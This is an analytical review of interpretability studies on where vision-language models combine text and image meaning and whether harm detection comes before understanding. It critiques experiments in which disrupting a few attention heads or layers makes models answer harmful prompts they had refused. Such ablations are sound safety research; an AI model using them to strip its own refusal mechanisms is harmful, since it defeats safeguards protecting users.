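When a vision-language model tells a user to drink the bleach in a picture, it may never have combined the question with the picture, or it may have detected the danger and answered anyway. Finding that semantic understanding arises in late layers doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to look at the prompts the model answered and check whether a harm signal was present before the reply began.

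## Where the meaning of text and image is assembled

To ask whether a model recognises harm before it understands a prompt, researchers need a testable definition of understanding. Under one workable definition, a layer represents a kind of meaning if its hidden states change when only that meaning changes and stay similar when only the wording changes. The table uses harmless prompts to separate four kinds of meaning.

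| Kind of meaning | First prompt | Second prompt | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | "How do I kill the process?" | "How do I kill the weeds?" | The word "kill" |
| Sentence meaning | "Does the server restart the printer?" | "Does the printer restart the server?" | Every word |
| Speaker's purpose | "How do I kill the process?", from someone whose laptop has frozen | The same question, from someone who wants to interrupt a colleague's slideshow | The whole question |
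| Joint meaning of text and image | "Is this safe to eat?" beside a strawberry | "Is this safe to eat?" beside a wild mushroom | The text |

A model can represent the speaker's purpose only if the prompt contains clues to it, such as a complaint about the frozen laptop. If two people send exactly the same prompt for different reasons, the hidden states are identical.

Changing only the picture isn't enough to test joint meaning, because the states may differ just because the pictures do. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) offers a stricter definition. At each layer, it divides what the image states $x_V$ and the text states $x_L$ reveal about the answer $Y$ into four parts:

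$$I(x_V, x_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S.$$

$R$ is the information that the image states and the text states both contain. $U_V$ is the information found only in the image states, $U_L$ is the information found only in the text states, and $S$, the synergy, is available only from both together. In the earlier example that paired bleach and milk with two questions each, neither the picture nor the question alone predicts the label. If all four combinations are equally common, the full bit of information about the label is synergy at the input.

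Once the question tokens have attended to the picture, the text states alone may contain the answer, and that information then counts towards $U_L$. A fall in synergy can therefore mean that the model has assembled the joint meaning of text and image.

### Text models: form first, then meaning

In an older account of text models, early layers handle form and middle layers compose meaning. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) developed this account into four stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. When they deleted a single layer or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. The main exception was deleting the first layer, which ruined the predictions.

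In the first stage, detokenization, the model joins pieces of text into words and names. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which a tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Lad and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do, which the model would need in order to join neighbouring pieces.

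In the second stage, the model builds features, first for grammar and then for richer meaning. The logit lens shows little progress towards the next word during this stage. From about halfway through the network, components turn the features into predictions, and the last layers remove features that would add noise.

This account places word meaning in the first layers and much of sentence meaning in the first half of the model. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. They also rely largely on other researchers' probing and patching studies for the second stage, so their own deletion experiments are only indirect evidence of where meaning forms.

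### The claim that meaning comes after safety

Li and colleagues place the analysis of meaning later. They divide safety-trained models into early layers for preliminary sentence processing, safety layers for detecting malicious intent, and later layers for analysing meaning. Given their safety-layer ranges, this analysis would begin at layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (41% of the depth) and layer 15 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat (47%). They support this division with attention maps, differences between harmless prompts, and a transplant of layers between models.

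The attention maps plot how much attention each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Phi-3-mini gives to each token in short questions such as "What is the largest country". Before the safety layers, attention went mainly to words such as "how" and "the". It moved gradually towards meaningful words within the safety layers, and after them went only to key phrases.

These maps show which positions the heads read from, but not what information they extract. The late attention to "largest country" could occur because the model has already processed the question's meaning and is retrieving words for its reply. The gradual shift also suggests that semantic processing overlaps with the safety layers instead of starting after them.

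Li and colleagues' second piece of evidence comes from the random pairs of harmless prompts in the angular-gap experiment. In Phi-3-mini, the cosine similarity between the two prompts' last-token states starts to vary much more from pair to pair after the safety layers. They attribute this spread to differences in meaning.

However, the spread may reflect the variety of upcoming replies more than the model's grasp of the questions. The model also uses the last token to produce the first word of its reply, and harmless questions have different answers. Pairs of malicious prompts differ little at any layer, which Li and colleagues connect to refusals beginning in much the same way. If the spread measured understanding, this small difference would mean that the model barely distinguishes a question about fraud from one about explosives.

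In the transplant, Li and colleagues replaced layers 16 to 31 of the Llama-3-8B base model with the same layers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked the models 100 malicious questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence, detail and relevance. The average rose from 1.88 for the base model to 3.19 for the hybrid. Transplanting the lower half instead gave only 2.03. The upper-half hybrid showed no tendency to refuse, so the safety-trained model's upper half isn't enough to produce refusals without its lower half.

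The result shows that instruction training improved answers mostly through changes in the upper half. It doesn't show where understanding happens, because both models had already learned to understand language in pre-training, and a transplant can reveal only what later training changed. The scoring also penalises short answers. When asked how to rob a bank, the base model gave three brief sentences that were on topic, so it had apparently understood the question. (The cut also doesn't match the proposed stages, since layers 13 to 15 come after the safety layers but belong to the first half.)

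### Separating content from the reply

A better test would separate the content of a prompt from the reply the model is about to give. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) did this with pictures in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. They asked vision-language models to classify each picture by choosing from ten lettered options, such as "A: dog, B: cat", and changed the order of the options between pictures, so two pictures of dogs could need different letters.

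The share of a last-token state's nearest neighbours that came from the same class peaked at about 0.9. This happened at layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (38% of the depth), layer 16 of 32 in InternVL2-8B (50%) and layer 20 of 36 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (56%). In later layers the share fell below 0.4, because the states regrouped by letter. The states therefore group by the picture's content in the middle of the network and by the coming reply later.

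The correct letter is a simple case of joint meaning because it depends on both the picture and the order of the options, while the class depends only on the picture. On other multiple-choice tests, Palacios and colleagues found that a linear probe's accuracy levelled off at about layer 14 in LLaVA (44%), and that the peak layers did not change for InternVL2 and OneVision. Accuracy measured with the logit lens rose later in all three models. An answer that depends on text and image can thus be decoded in the same layer as the picture's class or soon after, well before the model expresses it as a word.

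These tests use everyday pictures and short answers. Working out that someone intends to eat a poisonous mushroom may take more steps than choosing the letter for "mushroom".

### From the picture to the question

Causal attention prevents image tokens from using a request that comes after them, so the joint meaning has to form at later tokens. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) confirmed this in two models, where changing the request left the image states identical at every layer.

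To find out how information travels from the picture to the last token, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used attention knockout. This method stops tokens in one part of the prompt from attending to tokens in another part at selected layers. If the answer then becomes less likely, the blocked connection carried useful information. Writing $p_1$ for the normal probability of the model's answer and $p_2$ for its probability after the knockout, they measured

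$$\text{change} = \frac{p_2-p_1}{p_1}\times 100\%.$$

Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They used six kinds of question about photographs, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, and kept only questions the model answered correctly. Each knockout covered a window of nine layers.

Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image reduced the answer's probability at two depths. The average drop was about 60% around layers 0 to 4 (the first 10% of the depth). Around layer 10 (25% of the depth), it was about 21% for four of the question types and smaller for the other two. Blocking the last token from attending directly to the image had almost no effect in most cases, but blocking it from attending to the question reduced the probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Most of the visual information therefore reached the last token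 through the question tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also separated the image patches containing the objects in the question from the rest. The rest accounted for most of the first drop, while the patches with the relevant objects mattered most around layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole image and then details of the relevant objects. For example, with "Is this safe to eat?", the question tokens might receive information about a forest scene first and about the mushroom in someone's hand a few layers later.

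In the middle layers, the probability of the correct answer in lower case, as measured by the logit lens, rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%. After about layer 20 (50% depth), the capitalised version replaced it, so the second half of the network was partly determining the form of an answer that was already available.

The two stages may be less distinct than they seem. A nine-layer window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8, while one centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. The windows overlap, so the experiment can't locate a precise boundary between the stages.

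The early stage also fits poorly with a finding from Palacios and colleagues. They left image tokens unprocessed in the first layers and stopped text tokens from attending to them there. Even when this covered the first six layers, performance stayed above 90% of normal, on a scale where zero is performance without the image. The most damaging five-layer windows were centred around layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (25% of the depth), layer 12 of 32 in InternVL2-8B (38%) and layer 16 of 36 in OneVision-4B (44%).

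Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the measures. If an answer's probability fell by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36, it could still be the most likely answer, in which case Palacios and colleagues' accuracy score would not change. Model size may matter too. Zhang and colleagues report that the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 receives less information from the irrelevant patches in the first stage than the 13B version does.

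Text tokens can't skip the early layers in the same way. When Palacios and colleagues removed only a few of these layers for text-only prompts, performance on language tasks fell almost to chance. They suggest that text tokens need those layers for detokenization, while image tokens mostly don't because they have already passed through an encoder.

### How late the model still needs the picture

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, set the image tokens to zero at different layers in seven models. Doing this in shallow layers sharply reduced accuracy, but after layers 18 to 20 (56% to 63% of the depth in the 32-layer version of LLaVA-1.5) it usually made little difference. By then, the models had apparently copied the necessary image information to the text tokens.

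LLaVA-1.5 and three other models also lost accuracy when the image tokens were zeroed at a much deeper layer, such as layer 29 (91%). Song and colleagues interpret this as a "review" in which the model processes the image again. But if zeroing the tokens at layer 25 removed the image from all later layers and did little harm, the model can't have needed to process it again at layer 29. The late drop may instead occur because later layers suddenly receive zeros in place of ordinary vectors.

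In a separate test, Song and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL answer from intermediate layers. Accuracy was close to zero before layer 18, or 64% of the depth if they used the 28-layer version. They take this as evidence that the model hadn't yet fused the image and text. But like the logit lens, this test requires the state to be in the final layer's format. In Palacios and colleagues' models, a probe could read the answer before the state was converted to that format.

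### Different circuits for text and pictures

A model might process the word "mushroom" and a picture of a mushroom with the same components or with separate ones. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested this with five tasks, each in a text and an image version. One task was to count items, such as bananas, in a list of words or in a picture. The others covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

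In tests, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B were usually more accurate with text than with pictures. Qwen2-VL-7B solved 99.2% of the arithmetic problems in text but only 67.6% in pictures. There were exceptions, such as object counting, where Pixtral-12B scored 66.1% with pictures and 49.3% with text.

The researchers looked for the circuit behind each version of a task, meaning the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that could largely reproduce the model's answers. They paired each prompt with another that had a different answer. Patching every component separately would take too long, so they estimated each component's effect on the output by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by the output's average sensitivity to that activation. They then kept the components with the highest estimates and replaced the activations of all the others with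 those from the second prompt.

To measure how well a circuit works, they used the difference $D$ between the scores of the correct answer and the other prompt's answer:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}}-D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}}-D_{\text{none}}},$$

where $D_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $D_{\text{none}}$ from a run with every component replaced. They added components until faithfulness passed 80%. On average, this took 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images.

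Nikankin and colleagues divided each text and image circuit by token position into a data part (the list or picture), a query part (the question) and an answer part (the last token). They measured how many components the text and image circuits shared, corrected for chance. The overall overlap was 18%.

| Part of the circuit | Average overlap | Effect of swapping it between text and image |
|---|---|---|
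| Data | Near zero | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Little change |
| Answer | 38% | Little change |

The last column comes from an interchange test. To test the query part, the researchers ran the text task with the image circuit's query part and the text circuit's data and answer parts, then did the reverse for the image task. They compared the results with those from swapping in random components. The query parts were interchangeable even though they shared few components, but the data parts were not.

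The low overlap doesn't prove that text and images normally depend on separate mechanisms. The search keeps only enough components to reach 80% faithfulness, so when several components can do the same job, it might select one for text and another for images. The successful swaps suggest that the models have this redundancy. But redundancy can't explain the failed data swaps, which are the best evidence that the main difference lies in how the model processes the list or picture itself.

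Nikankin and colleagues then compared each image token with the tokens of the matching text at each layer and took the highest cosine similarity. The average rose slowly and became high only in later layers, after much of the information had already moved to the question and the last token. Copying later image states into earlier layers raised accuracy, which suggests that the delay reduces accuracy. In Gemma-3-12B, however, similarity was high through most of the layers.

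These circuits come from harmless tasks with one-word answers, so they may not apply to dangerous prompts. Still, they may explain why MiniCPM-2.6 gave more unsafe answers to Röttger and colleagues' prompts when part of the meaning was in a picture. The model may process the question equally well in both versions but have a less usable representation of the object when it is shown in a picture.

### What newer models change

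Qwen3-VL makes the order harder to describe because its DeepStack design adds visual features at several early layers as well as at the input. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) compared its 8B version with LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Through the LENS*. At three layers of each model, they sorted the states of image and text tokens from captioned pictures into 8,192 groups by similarity. They called a group mixed if image tokens and text tokens each made up less than 80% of it.

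| Model | At 25% of the depth | At 50% | Deepest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 mixed groups (layer 8 of 32) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29, 91%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 mixed groups (layer 9 of 36) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27, 75%) |

*Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers. In LLaVA, image and text states become steadily more mixed through the layers. In Qwen3-VL, they mix early, separate, and then partly mix again. Kachko and colleagues link the early mixing to the added visual features, although *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the main visual input determines Qwen3-VL's answers about photographs. The added features have more influence when the main input is degraded.

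A mixed group shows that related pictures and words have similar states. One group in Qwen3-VL, for example, contains image patches and text about polar bears. Similar states aren't the same as joint meaning, because a caption usually repeats what its picture shows. The groups are therefore better evidence of shared information, $R$, than of synergy, $S$, in the earlier formula.

Other studies put the alignment of words and pictures much earlier. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), researchers chose a word such as "Jupiter" and generated an image whose state at a given layer of Gemma matched the word's state. Even images matched at layer 1 looked like the concept. The paper argues that the logit lens, used in earlier work, is poorly suited to detecting such early alignment.

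*Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) also reports very early fusion in Gemma models, at layers 1 and 2, but it uses an unusual definition of fusion: the first layer where the model's states for a plain image and for the same image with text added to it have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Qwen3-VL-4B never reaches this threshold, peaking at 0.851 at layer 35 of 36 (97%). Qwen3.5-4B doesn't reach it either, but its similarity is 0.933 at layer 1 and then declines, so a threshold of 0.90 would place its fusion at layer 1.

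Even a clear representation of the picture may have little effect on the answer. In *From Perception to Integration* (2026), linear readouts from image states did better than question-only controls at most layers, while swapping in image states from another example changed the answers at some layers.

The speaker's purpose is the hardest to locate in the layers. The closest evidence comes from Li, Song and colleagues, who found sparse-autoencoder features for intent at layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (34% of the way through), but those features came from harmful text prompts. A stricter study would keep the picture and question fixed and vary only the clues about why the person is asking.

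Semantic understanding has no single onset layer, because different kinds of meaning emerge at different layers. If a harm signal appeared at layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model might already have combined the words of the question, but the image's class wouldn't be clearest at the last token until layer 12, and answers that depend on both text and image wouldn't be fully decodable until about layer 14. The harm signal would then come after one kind of understanding and before another. A single region for semantic understanding, such as Wang and colleagues' "fused layers", is therefore informative only if the researchers state which kind of meaning they measured.

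## The evidence that safety perception comes before semantic understanding

Wang and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms in vision-language models act on a prompt before the models fully understand it. They tested three models from 2023 (MiniGPT-v2-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B), each with 32 layers. When they disrupted five attention heads, chosen from a group concentrated in the earlier layers, the models answered many prompts they had previously refused. But harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters only near the middle of the network.

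### Three capacities and their layers

The argument divides the model's processing into three capacities. Safety perception covers both recognition and refusal. The model reaches semantic understanding when it has built rich internal representations of the input, which may not yet match any words it could produce. Alignment for linguistic expression comes last, when the hidden states are close enough to the output vocabulary for the model to express their content.

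Safety perception and semantic understanding each have their own layers. Safety layers are those where a minimal disturbance greatly raises attack success. Fused layers hold rich semantic information that the output vocabulary doesn't yet constrain, while alignment layers are close to that vocabulary. Finding a safety layer requires disturbing layers and measuring the change in attack success, but Wang and colleagues look for fused layers by observing hidden states. They set no threshold for how much semantic information a fused layer must hold.

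### Which heads do refusals depend on?

The method for scoring heads comes from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, a study of text models. (The same two lead authors wrote *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*.) Researchers run the model on a set of prompts and stack the final-layer states into a matrix $M$. They then apply singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest patterns in a matrix:

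$$M = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The first column of $U$, written $u$, describes the strongest pattern. The researchers disrupt one head $h$, run the same prompts again and obtain a new vector $u_{\setminus h}$. The head's importance score is the angle between the two:

$$R(h) = \arccos\left|u \cdot u_{\setminus h}\right|.$$

A large angle means the final states depend heavily on that head, but it doesn't show whether the model has moved towards answering. Zhou and colleagues assume that it has, because a safety-trained model's refusals are very consistent and any departure from them is likely to be towards compliance. But a head whose disruption turned the reply into gibberish would also get a high score.

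The score may also miss some important heads. Zhou and colleagues give dimensions for $U$ that imply one row per prompt, so each entry of $u$ measures how strongly one prompt shows the main pattern. Suppose two prompts both have the final state (10, 0), and disrupting a head changes both to (0, 10). The states have turned by 90 degrees, but $u$ doesn't change, so the score is zero. If the disruption instead changes only one state, from (10, 0) to (5, 0), the score is about 18 degrees. A head that affects every refusal in exactly the same way could therefore go unnoticed. This problem disappears if the columns of $M$ are the prompts, but Wang and colleagues don't state which layout they used.

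To disrupt a head, they multiply its query or key weights by a tiny number. The head then spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, so it outputs an average of the information from all these tokens instead of information from selected ones.

Wang and colleagues scored every head on 100 harmful examples from MM-SafetyBench that the model had refused, and again on 100 ordinary questions about photographs from a set named COCO-VQA. They kept the heads that ranked highly for the harmful examples but not for the ordinary ones:

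$$I = \text{top-}k(\text{harmful}) \setminus \text{top-}k(\text{harmless}).$$

The ten highest-scoring heads that remained were concentrated in the earlier layers. Disrupting the top five raised attack success on previously refused prompts by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 67 in MiniGPT-v2. The average rise across the three models was 47 points, which implies a rise of only about 15 points in Qwen-VL.

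### Other reasons why these heads could matter

Subtracting the heads that matter for ordinary questions is a sensible control, because early heads may get high scores for any kind of prompt. A change in an early head affects every later layer, so it has more opportunity to alter the final state than a change in a late head. But the subtraction removes a head only if it ranks in the top $k$ for harmless prompts. If $k$ is 10, a head that ranks tenth for harmful prompts and eleventh for harmless ones still counts as specific to safety.

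The two sets of prompts also require different skills. Many MM-SafetyBench pictures contain a printed phrase that the model has to read, while COCO-VQA mostly asks about objects and scenes. A head that helps the model read printed words could therefore rank highly on the harmful set but not on COCO-VQA. Without that head, the model might miss the dangerous phrase and give a harmless or irrelevant reply.

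Wang and colleagues would count that reply as a successful attack, because they only check for listed refusal phrases. Zhou and colleagues used a similar list but, after checking outputs by hand, also counted very short or repetitive replies as failed attacks. Wang and colleagues' list includes phrases such as "It's important to note", so a full answer with a caveat could count as a refusal. If disrupting a head only removed the caveat, measured attack success would rise.

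Wang and colleagues don't report a control that disrupts five random heads from the same layers. This control matters more than usual here because they selected prompts that the models had refused. Attack success therefore started at zero, and even a disruption that changed replies at random could have raised it.

A more direct test would be to ask the disrupted model to read out the phrase in each picture. If it could still read the phrase but no longer refused, the heads' role would be closer to safety perception.

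### Where did the 100 refusals come from?

Most of Wang and colleagues' results use the version of MM-SafetyBench in which each picture pairs a generated image with a printed phrase. Without any intervention, MiniGPT-v2 answered 98.93% of these 1,680 prompts (about 18 refusals), LLaVA-1.5 answered 97.86% (about 36) and Qwen-VL answered 91.49% (about 143). Only Qwen-VL refused enough prompts to supply the 100 examples used to score attention heads.

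The missing examples may have come from the pictures that contain only the image or only the phrase. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 refused 41.92% of malicious prompts in an analysis for which the paper describes the full set of 5,040 pairs. The model refused 12.79% on the combined pictures alone. It would be easy to find 100 examples at refusal rates like these.

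The two studies also got different results for the combined pictures. LLaVA-1.5 refused 12.79% of prompts in one study and 2.14% in the other. Both used nearly the same phrases to identify refusals, so the difference probably comes from the wording of the prompts, the settings or the subset of questions tested.

If the refusals came from the other pictures, the sample may include the same question up to three times. It would also underrepresent the combined pictures, on which the models usually fail. If LLaVA-1.5 refuses only 2% of prompts, many of those refusals may be borderline cases that a small disturbance could reverse. The 59-point increase shows how fragile these refusals are, but it may not apply to a model with stronger safety training.

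### How Wang and colleagues locate understanding

Wang and colleagues supported the second half of the argument with three observations of hidden states. The first used t-SNE plots of the last token's state for harmful prompts from MM-SafetyBench, VLGuard and FigStep, and harmless prompts from three general tests, COCO-VQA, ScienceQA and MM-Vet. In MiniGPT-v2, the two kinds of prompt were mixed in the early layers, formed clearer clusters around layer 15 (47% of the depth) and became mixed again in deeper layers. They conclude that semantic understanding develops in the middle layers and that later layers fail to preserve the distinction.

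The plots show only layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 31, so a separation that first appears at layer 15 could have formed at any layer from 11 to 15.

Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the plots. As a baseline for their defence, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the unmodified models' output scores, using about 330 examples. In MiniGPT-v2, it classified 98.7% of MM-SafetyBench prompts and 86.8% of VLGuard prompts correctly. Harmfulness was therefore still easy to decode at the end of the network, where the plot showed the two classes mixed together. The same could be true at layer 5, so mixed clusters in the early layers are weak evidence that the model can't yet tell the prompts apart.

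Wang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last token at each layer and counted how many of the five highest-scoring tokens were readable words. The share of readable words fluctuated at first, then rose steadily after layer 15 in MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5 and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL. They interpret the fluctuation as growing understanding and the rise as alignment with language, so they chose layers 15 and 18 as the fused layers.

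A rise in readable words from the logit lens shows that the states are approaching the format of the output. The model may have worked out the prompt's meaning in earlier layers, since the logit lens often gives meaningless tokens for states that a probe can read.

For the third observation, Wang and colleagues gave the models pictures and texts with the same content, one at a time, and averaged the hidden states over each input. The cosine similarity between the two averages rose with depth. They take this as evidence that the layers after the fused layers specialise in linguistic expression.

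The similarity between a picture and its description could equally be evidence of understanding, since a model that represents both in the same way has captured something about their shared meaning. If so, understanding would continue to develop well after layer 15. Similarity between unrelated pictures and texts would be a useful baseline, because hidden states can become more alike with depth regardless of content. Either way, the test can't detect joint meaning, because the model never processes a picture and a text together.

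### Is the separation understanding or recognition?

The t-SNE plots show whether harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. That is evidence of harmfulness recognition, which is part of Wang and colleagues' definition of safety perception. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* used similar plots of text prompts as evidence about safety.

The results could therefore describe two parts of one safety process, in which early heads extract the features needed for a refusal and middle layers organise them so that harmful and harmless prompts fall into separate groups. The order would then be unsurprising, because features have to be extracted before they can be organised.

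To measure understanding separately, researchers would need prompts that differ in meaning but not in harmfulness. For example, a probe could test whether the model has linked "this" in a question to a strawberry or to a loaf of bread in the picture. If a harm signal appeared at layer 8 and this link at layer 15, on comparable prompts and by the same kind of measure, that would be evidence that safety perception comes first.

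The two measures also cover different parts of the sequence. Disrupting a head changes its output at every token, including the image tokens and the words of the question. The t-SNE plots show only the last token, where information can arrive in later layers. This difference alone tends to make safety appear earlier than understanding.

### Do the prompts differ in more than harmfulness?

The harmful and harmless prompts in the t-SNE plots came from different datasets. FigStep images show printed numbered lists, COCO-VQA uses everyday photographs, and ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions, often with diagrams. A model could separate these inputs by their appearance, topic or type of question.

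Zheng and colleagues classified prompts as harmful or harmless using only activations from LLaVA's image encoder, before the language model had processed anything. The classifier was right for 93% to 94% of prompts in MM-SafetyBench and its harmless counterparts, which mimic the layout of the harmful pictures but cover subjects such as daily activities and economics. A model therefore doesn't have to combine the picture with the question to tell most of these prompts apart.

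On VLGuard, where harmful content can appear in the image or the text, the image encoder scored 50%, no better than chance. Activations from the language model's attention heads at the last token scored 98.4%. This is better evidence that the language model contributes something, although a dangerous word in the instruction could be enough to produce the higher score.

Wang and colleagues partly address the problem with structurally similar pairs. They used harmless counterparts to MM-SafetyBench from the same source as Zheng and colleagues, and harmful and benign samples from within VLGuard. With only ten training examples, the linear classifier on the unmodified models' outputs scored between 94.6% and 98.6% on the MM-SafetyBench pairs. On VLGuard it scored 70.9% for MiniGPT-v2 and 88.0% for Qwen-VL. (The 90.3% for LLaVA-1.5 is hard to interpret, because its AUROC was exactly 50%, no better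 than chance.)

So an obvious difference in format can't explain all of the separation. But this test used only the final output, so it doesn't show where in the network the separation arises. Repeating the test at every layer would give much better evidence than the t-SNE plots.

### How far apart are the layers?

Wang and colleagues also had to choose one safety layer in each model for a defence that projects later representations onto earlier layers. They chose the closest safety layer before the fused layer. The table shows their choices for the three main models and four others in the appendix. The percentages assume that Qwen2.5-VL is the 28-layer version.

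| Model | Safety layer | Fused layer | Layers between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 13 (41% of the depth) | 15 (47%) | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13 (41%) | 15 (47%) | 2 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 17 (53%) | 18 (56%) | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 17 (61%) | 18 (64%) | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18 (56%) | 20 (63%) | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20 (50%) | 21 (53%) | 1 |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B, fine-tuned | 6 (19%) | 12 (38%) | 6 |

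The selection rule guarantees that the safety layer comes first in every row, so the seven rows are not seven separate confirmations of the order. The rule also makes the gap as small as possible. Many of the high-scoring heads lie in earlier layers than those in the table, so they are farther from the fused layers than the table shows.

Even so, the table makes it hard to describe safety as an early process and understanding as a middle one. Wang and colleagues themselves place one of Qwen-VL's safety layers at 53% of its depth. A head in that layer can use nearly everything the model has computed by layer 18. The t-SNE plots are five layers apart and the logit lens depends on format, so a gap of one or two layers is too small to establish an order.

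Layer 15 is a reasonable estimate of when LLaVA-1.5-7B has combined a simple question with a picture, given Palacios and colleagues' results for picture classes (layer 12) and multiple-choice answers (about layer 14). But the chosen safety layer, layer 13, falls between those two.

### Safety heads in text models

Zhou and colleagues found stronger evidence for early safety heads in text models. They disrupted each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat separately. Most had a negligible effect on refusals, but head 26 in layer 2 (6% of the depth) had a large one. Disrupting the most important head for each harmful query raised average attack success from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B. The model's scores on five general tests, including reading comprehension and science questions, fell only slightly when they disrupted its safety heads, so general damage probably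 doesn't explain the increase in attack success.

However, the result depends heavily on the type of ablation. Zhou and colleagues compared even attention, the method that Wang and colleagues later used, with shrinking a head's output almost to zero. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they selected groups of one to five heads that mattered across a whole dataset. Using even attention raised attack success by an average of 68 and 63 points on two test sets, while shrinking the output raised it by 2 points on one and had no effect on the other. The two methods' lists of the ten most important heads also had little overlap.

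A head with even attention still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average of the whole prompt. That average may distort what later layers compute, whereas other heads may compensate for a missing output. If so, the large increase shows that the model is sensitive to a corrupted signal from these heads, but is weaker evidence that refusals need their normal output. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, chose heads by another criterion and found that removing up to 20 supposed safety heads from three text models reversed at most one refusal per model.

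When Zhou and colleagues searched for groups of heads that work together, attack success generally peaked at about three disrupted heads and then declined, because disrupting more made the model produce nonsense. A drop in attack success can therefore reflect incoherence rather than greater safety.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the attention weights of a safety-trained model with those of its base model and kept everything else. The hybrid refused almost as well as the safety-trained model, so the attention heads must have learned most of their role in refusal during pre-training, before safety training. An early safety head is therefore more likely to extract information about the request than to decide whether the request is acceptable. Zhou and colleagues describe safety heads mainly as feature extractors.

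### Safety heads found with few examples

Zheng and colleagues used linear probes to look for safety heads in vision-language models. They trained a separate probe on each head's output at the last token in LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat. When trained on 10% of the MM-SafetyBench data, the probes for more than half of the heads, spread over many layers, classified prompts with over 80% accuracy.

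So many heads carry this information that high accuracy alone can't distinguish a special group. Zheng and colleagues therefore reduced the training data to 0.1%, or two examples, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections. Only a few heads still reached high accuracy consistently, and the researchers named them safety heads.

Removing 32 of these safety heads lowered the refusal rate by 15% and hardly changed performance on MM-Vet, a test of general ability. Removing 32 random heads made the model produce irrelevant replies. This control is useful, but it suggests that the random heads were more important for the model's general functioning, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Removing 64 safety heads also caused a large drop in general ability.

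The effect is smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found when they disrupted five heads in LLaVA-1.5. If the 15% means percentage points and the model started from the 41.92% refusal rate, removing 32 heads eliminated about a third of its refusals, compared with 59% for the five heads. The methods may explain part of the difference, since Zheng and colleagues shrank the heads' activations almost to zero, while Wang and colleagues spread their heads' attention evenly.

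The probes also select heads by a different criterion, how well each head separates the two classes. A head can carry clear information about harm that later layers don't use, or it can supply something essential to a refusal without separating the classes by itself. Finding separable classes in many layers fits poorly with the idea that the distinction is confined to a few middle layers.

### Blocking whole layers in newer models

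Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, blocked whole layers instead of individual heads. They judged the replies with a trained classifier, which avoids some of the problems with relying on refusal phrases. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blocking layers 12 to 14, which are 43% to 50% of the way through the model's 28 layers, greatly increased attack success. In LLaVA-OneVision-8B, blocking layers 16 to 18 had the largest effect. Those layers are at 44% to 50% of the depth if the model has 36 layers.

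In both results, the layers that matter most for safety are near the middle. For the Qwen2.5-VL family, they are three to five layers before the safety layer that Wang and colleagues chose, so the two methods give different locations.

Fu and colleagues then measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separate at each layer of LLaVA-OneVision. They took 500 prompts from a jailbreak set and 500 from MM-Vet, reduced the number of dimensions, and calculated three measures of separation. All three began to rise sharply around layer 16, peaked at layer 17 and then declined. The separation was strongest in the same layers where blocking did the most damage.

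These are roughly the same two kinds of evidence that Wang and colleagues used, an intervention to locate safety and a separation of classes to locate understanding, but in this model both point to the same depth. Fu and colleagues interpret both as signs of a safety mechanism. Their prompts came from different datasets, so the separation may partly reflect differences in style. Blocking a layer also removes everything it does, including any contribution to general understanding.

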